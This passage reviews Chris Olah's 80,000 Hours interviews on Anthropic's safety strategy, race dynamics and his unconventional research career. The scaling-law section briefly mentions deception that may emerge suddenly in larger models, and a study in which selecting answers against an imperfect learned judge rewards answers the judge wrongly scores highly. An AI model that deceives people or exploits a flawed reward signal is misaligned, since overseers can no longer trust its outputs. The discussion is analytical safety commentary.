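Wiblin expected Olah to lean more on Anthropic's small size. It would do a much larger share of the world's safety research than of its work on large models, so surely it would help more than it hurt? Olah thought that comparison left out how much more effective safety research becomes with access to large models. He supposed, for illustration, that Anthropic put 50% of its effort into safety, that another lab put in 5%, and that access made the work 20 times as effective:

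Anthropic: 0.50 × 20 = 10
Other lab: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
Ratio: 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200

Nobody had measured the factor of 20, and Olah didn't claim that anyone had. But it accounts for most of the ratio, and it applies only if the other lab lacks large models. If the other lab has them too, as OpenAI does, both labs get the same factor and the ratio falls to 10. That ratio is per unit of effort, so a rival ten times Anthropic's size would do as much safety research in total.

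Olah's examples of research that needed large models were the multimodal neurons and some work on learning from human preferences. He had studied the multimodal neurons at OpenAI, where he already had access to large models. His examples therefore support the value of access, but they don't show that he needed a new company to get it. His better argument was that Anthropic would integrate safety, interpretability and the training of large models more tightly than other labs did, though he didn't quantify the benefit.

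### Scaling laws for safety

Training models of many sizes might also let researchers predict safety problems. A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's size, data or computing power and its performance. For size, it has roughly the form

loss = a × size^(−k)

where loss measures the model's errors and a and k are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which researchers can extend to models that nobody has built. Olah, who credited the idea to Jared Kaplan, hoped that alignment might follow a similar law, depending on a model's size and the amount of human feedback in its training. Safety research would then no longer always be "playing catch-up".

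He called this extremely speculative and gave a good reason to doubt it. Overall loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities, such as some kinds of arithmetic, can appear suddenly. If deception appears in the same way, a trend drawn through smaller models won't predict it.

One result from 2022 comes fairly close to what he wanted. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied what happens when a system relies too heavily on an imperfect imitation of human judgement. In one of their set-ups, a model wrote many answers and the imitation picked the best. If d measures how far this selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, their true quality changed by about

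d × (α − β × d)

Quality rises until d = α ÷ 2β and then falls, because the selection increasingly favours answers that the imitation mistakenly scores highly. The constants α and β changed smoothly with the imitation's size, so researchers could estimate in advance how far to trust a larger one. This is a scaling law for one kind of failure, but the experiment used another model in place of the humans, and the law doesn't measure whether a system is trying to deceive people.

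### Speeding up the race

Wiblin worried that a company like Anthropic would speed up the development of the dangerous models it was meant to make safe. Olah had a lot of sympathy for this concern. He didn't think progress was harmful in itself, but he feared races in which companies cut corners. He said that how much a company contributed to a race would depend on its conduct, including whether its models were just below the largest in the field or bigger than them, and how it marketed them. A flashy demonstration might persuade other companies to spend huge sums, while a dry technical result would not.

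He was right about demonstrations. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by 2022 but didn't release it to the public, later explaining that it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its popularity did more to start a spending race than most technical advances. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. A year later, when Claude 3 outperformed OpenAI's best public model on many benchmarks, some people concerned with AI safety complained that they thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. Anthropic's defenders replied that it had never publicly promised this, and that a company without leading models would struggle to attract researchers, raise money or influence policy.

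Anthropic is now at the frontier. It had well over 1,000 employees by 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. About a week later, Epoch found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude's score. Olah's test was about size, but a rival deciding how much to spend probably cares more about scores. If so, Anthropic is now in the position he thought more likely to fuel a race.

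In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay.

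If that is roughly right, it gives some support to Olah's claim that one company has only a marginal effect on the pace of the field. It also means Anthropic can't give the world much more time by slowing down alone. But a six-week delay is a poor guide to what the field would look like if Anthropic had never existed, because its rivals have spent years planning with Anthropic as a serious competitor.

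## The second interview on becoming a researcher without a degree

Olah helped found Anthropic without any degree. In the career episode, he explains how that happened and what he thinks others can learn from it.

### From a Toronto courtroom to Anthropic

Olah left university to support an acquaintance on trial. In high school he had joined HackLab, a community technology space in Toronto. When the G20 summit came to the city, a HackLab member was doing security research, which included recording where temporary cameras went up. Police raided the man's house, found a hobby chemistry and electronics lab, and decided he was making bombs. Olah, then in his first year at university, started going to bail hearings and taking notes. He later took a year off to attend the trial full time.

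Olah didn't name the man to 80,000 Hours, but the details match the case of Byron Sonne, whom the Toronto Media Co-op describes as a HackLab member. According to CP24 (2012), a Toronto news channel, police arrested Sonne days before the June 2010 summit and he spent 11 months in jail. A judge acquitted him on all charges on 15 May 2012, as Maclean's reported in *Guilty of curiosity* (2012). Wiblin says in his introduction that Olah dropped out in 2009, which must be a slip. Olah doubts that he helped much. He thinks his most useful contribution was transcribing an interrogation and putting it on YouTube, where the lawyers could click a line to jump to that point in the video.

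During long lulls in the case, Olah designed 3D printers, then worked with a friend on a startup making open-source design software for them. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel had set up to give people under 20 an alternative to college. The fellowship pays $100,000 over two years. Business Wire's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of "20 Under 20" Thiel Fellows* (2012) lists Olah as a 19-year-old who wanted to use 3D printing "to reduce the scope of scarcity".

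Olah had dinner with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky said the project didn't seem valuable but looked like a great way to develop skills. Olah was miffed, and it took him a few years to agree. He now thinks a lack of open-source software was never what held 3D printers back.

About a year into the fellowship, Olah switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, whom he knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series as practice for it. For six months to a year, Nielsen treated Olah basically like one of his graduate students. Olah then began emailing labs to ask if he could visit. He spent about a week on a message to Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher in Montreal, and was offered a PhD place, which he didn't take up. After he gave a talk at Google, the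 senior engineer Jeff Dean offered him an internship at Google Brain, a research group of about 30 people. The internship lasted two years and led to a permanent job. Olah later founded OpenAI's Clarity team, which did the circuits research, and left in December 2020 to help start Anthropic.

### His answer on university

Whether to go to university may be the question people email Olah about most. He thinks almost everyone who asks should go, because the alternative takes a lot of self-discipline, and many people don't work well without someone else setting the deadlines. For the rest, he looks at whether they have already carried out a large project without anyone making them. They also need to be able to support themselves.

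He based the test on the Thiel fellows he saw thrive. Many had done serious projects in software or science, and some already had degrees. Carnegie Mellon University (2012) reported that one fellow in Olah's class, Jimmy Koppel, had taken summer courses to complete a dual degree that December. The test seems to measure motivation well, but a finished project doesn't guarantee that its author will find a mentor or that an employer will look at it.

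Olah named two drawbacks that he thinks people underrate. The first is immigration. He said that almost all US visas require an undergraduate degree, and that his own, for an "alien of extraordinary ability", is the main option for people without one. He had no US visa during the fellowship, so he stayed in Canada and saw the other fellows only on visits. The second is social. He said that university makes it much easier for young people to find friends and partners, and that he hadn't understood how much he was giving up. At Google he tried to get to know PhD students about his age, but some of them called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his intern.

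The approval that came with the fellowship mattered more to Olah than the money. The adults in his life had opposed his unusual choices, but they "totally came around" once someone gave him $100,000. The fellowship partly took the place of a degree, but it was scarcer. The foundation picked only 20 people that year, which makes his path harder to copy than it sounds.

Olah had no general rule about graduate school. He said he tells people to compare the particular research groups they could join, in a university or a company, and ask where they would learn most.

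### Skills, taste and the research market

The most useful lesson Olah drew from his career was to look for valuable combinations of skills. He was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but for a while he may have been the best person in the world at the two together. Few people rank highly in two unrelated skills. In a field of 10,000 people, 1,000 are in the top tenth for technical knowledge, but if drawing ability is unrelated, only 50 of them are also in the top twentieth for drawing. Most combinations are useless, though, and Olah said choosing one takes some taste. He recommended pairing technical skill with managing people or with communication, and science with web development.

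Olah divides research ability into taste, which is choosing good problems and ways to approach them, and technique, which is carrying out the work. Taste is harder to learn because a researcher may have to finish a whole project to find out whether it was worth doing. As a shortcut, he suggests that students list problems that might be important and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10. A student who disagrees with a rating can discuss it with the mentor or run the experiment.

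He recommends learning technique through pair programming, in which two people work on code together. Much of the skill in using a computer is small habits that nobody thinks to write down, but a partner can pick them up by watching. Office workers rarely watch each other's screens, whereas a chemist's apprentice sees how the chemist handles a pipette.

Olah also believes in cold emails, although he says 99% of those he receives are terrible. Many ask for help with homework or for a phone call about getting into machine learning. He advises writing to a few people, preferably not the most famous, after studying their work closely. His own most effective emails were only a few paragraphs long, but he had read five of the person's papers first. Since so few people do this, he says, it isn't hard to send the best email a researcher gets that week.

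Olah ends his advice by comparing research to a market in which people invest in ideas. Working on a popular and important problem may bring the solution forward by a week or a month, which he considers worthwhile. Researchers can also try to beat the market by backing an idea that most of the field undervalues, which can work if they care about something others don't or have an insight others lack. His own bet was that people could understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. He thought it had succeeded, though he admitted that "the jury's still a little out".

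This is in tension with the exercise for developing taste. A student who learns to predict a mentor's ratings is learning what established researchers already think, and a problem the mentor rates at 2 is either a bad idea or an underrated one. Running the experiment is the only part of the exercise that can show which, but it is also the slow step the ratings were supposed to replace.

Olah invents units for small chances of large benefits. One is the "micromarriage", a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a future spouse. The blog Astral Codex Ten later recommended that its readers accumulate micromarriages.

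### Research debt

Olah's own combination of skills made him a well-known explainer. His most popular tutorial, on a type of neural network called an LSTM, has had several million readers, and he still regrets not making it slightly better. With three million readers, saving each one a second adds up to more than 800 hours.

Olah thinks most fields explain themselves badly. Reaching the frontier of mathematics, for example, is like climbing a mountain to which every generation adds more rock. Many researchers are proud of the climb, but Olah considers much of it unnecessary. In *Research Debt* (2017), he and the designer Shan Carter named the problem by analogy with "technical debt", which programmers build up when they write messy code to finish sooner. Research debt includes poor explanations, bad notation and ideas that nobody has properly digested, all of which make a field harder for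 newcomers to learn.

Olah told 80,000 Hours he found it mysterious that experts can work hard on an explanation readers can't follow, then make it worse by revising it. His guess is that experts have two things their readers lack. They already know the terms, so reading their own text puts no load on their working memory, which Olah believes holds about seven items. They also know why the subject is worth the effort. When readers complain, the experts add detail, which fills the readers' memory even faster. He suggests diagrams, notes on equations, reminders in the margin and fewer new terms. Many psychologists now put the limit of working memory nearer four items, which would make the problem worse.

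Bad explanations can also limit how large a field can grow before it splits. Suppose each of N researchers has H hours a year for keeping up with the field, spends *a* hours explaining their own work, and needs *b* hours to understand the work of each colleague. Everyone can follow everyone else only if

a + b × (N − 1) ≤ H

Olah and Carter gave no figures, so take H as 1,000 hours. With 20 hours of explaining and 2 hours of reading per colleague, the limit is

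N = 1 + (1,000 − 20) ÷ 2 = 491

If everyone spends 100 hours explaining, and this cuts the reading time to 1 hour, it becomes

N = 1 + (1,000 − 100) ÷ 1 = 901

So the field can nearly double in size before people have to specialise. Real researchers skip most papers, and fields split for other reasons too, so the exact limits mean little. The model is more useful for showing who does the extra work and who benefits. Better explanations take each researcher 80 extra hours and save each colleague one hour, so they save time overall only in a field of more than 81 people. Even in a large field, someone who writes better explanations while nobody else does spends the 80 hours and saves no time in return.

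### Distill

Olah hoped that an academic journal could reward such people. Distill, which he helped found, published clear explanations and interactive articles online. He described it as an adaptor, because an outstanding tutorial on a blog did little for an academic's career, but the same tutorial in a peer-reviewed journal might count towards a job or promotion.

By the time of the interview, he no longer believed two parts of this theory. The first was that a lack of reward was the main obstacle. A good interactive article might take five times as much work as an ordinary paper, so giving it equal credit wouldn't persuade many people to write one, and those who did write them had a strong internal motivation. The second was that the journal's endorsement would matter. It rarely did, because flexible institutions judged unusual work on its merits wherever it appeared, traditional ones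 dismissed Distill as too weird, and few were in between.

The 2017 essay already contained the first objection. Olah and Carter wrote that refining an idea can take as much effort as discovering it, but still identified lack of recognition as the underlying problem. They learned which of the two mattered more only after running a journal for several years.

When Wiblin asked whether Distill would shut down, Olah said it was valuable as an example and as a place to try new kinds of peer review, but took a lot to run. On 2 July 2021, almost six weeks before the episode came out, *Distill Hiatus* (2021) announced a one-year break. It gave the same two reasons and added burnout. Volunteer editors had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article, and then had to decide whether to accept work they had helped to shape.

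Distill's editors also wrote a fair share of its articles, which some critics called corrupt. In 2018 the editors expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as the team grew, but three years later they cited the appearance of corruption as a reason to doubt that a journal was the right structure. The circuits articles, including *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors*, came out in Distill while Olah was an editor. The break became permanent in practice, and Distill's website now describes it as a journal that "operated 2016-2021".

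### Testing the advice

All this advice comes from one person who succeeded. People who left university, wrote careful emails and got nowhere don't usually get interviewed about their methods. Olah was open about his luck, saying that the field was much smaller when he entered it and growing very fast, which made it easier to get in.

His career is also weaker evidence against formal training than it first appears. Through Nielsen's mentoring and the internship, he spent two and a half to three years learning from experienced researchers before he had a permanent research job. Even without a degree, he got much of what a doctoral student hopes to get from a supervisor.

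Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, had given much more conventional advice on the same show, in Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). He recommended a degree in computer science and mathematics, then a PhD in machine learning, with at least one published paper before applying. He said that research jobs usually required a PhD, and that people who try early on to be independent safety researchers "tend not to be very successful". He was helping to build a team, so he probably knew more than Olah about what employers wanted, though he had taken the PhD route himself.

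Leike and Olah disagree less than you'd expect from their careers. Leike said a PhD mattered for the research skills it teaches, and he accepted equivalent experience such as Google Brain's residency. He advised students to choose a supervisor with time for them over a famous one, and to read researchers' papers before meeting them at conferences. Olah gives nearly the same advice about emailing researchers. Leike also thought people rushed into safety work before they had the skills. By July 2023 he was co-leading OpenAI's effort to align superintelligent AI, and in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) he said the team particularly wanted machine learning researchers and engineers who had done little alignment work.

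Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler found a quicker way into AI research through engineering, as they described in Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018). Ziegler left a PhD at Stanford and spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He read one or two papers a day from a list of 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. He also rebuilt a handful of the systems, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day. He got the job, whereas the PhD might have taken six years. Olsson left a PhD in computational neuroscience with a master's degree and became a software engineer at OpenAI, then moved to Google Brain. She was later the first author of Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads.

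Their method is much easier to copy than Olah's because it has definite steps and aims at a particular job. But both had studied computer science at MIT, so their success shows that people can skip the PhD and gives little evidence about whether they can skip the first degree.

The same is true of Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and talked to 80,000 Hours about his career in September 2025. He has a mathematics degree from Cambridge but no PhD, and was running the team at 26. Nanda credited luck for most of his success, but said people can improve their chances of getting lucky by writing in public, contacting researchers they admire and agreeing to unusual projects. Olah did something similar with his blog and emails. Nanda had also mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom were working at major AI companies. This is better evidence than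 a single career, although he had picked many of the 50 for their promise, and some of those who weren't at major AI companies may have preferred nonprofits or universities.

### Getting into AI safety research in 2026

Newcomers now depend less on finding a mentor like Michael Nielsen. Fellowships pair them with experienced researchers for a few months and pay well. For its 2026 rounds, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000, two thirds of what Olah received for two years. The company reported that more than 80% of its first group of fellows produced papers and more than 40% later joined its staff.

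MATS, an independent programme that does similar work on a larger scale, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026. It reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. Both programmes have high success rates, but the rates cover only the people who got in. Both have far more applicants than places, and many of the people they choose would probably have entered the field another way.

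A degree isn't a strict requirement. Anthropic's job advertisements, for example, have asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. But the headline figures from the fellowships don't show how many successful applicants had no degree, and someone taking Olah's route now would compete with many people who have both a degree and a large project of their own.
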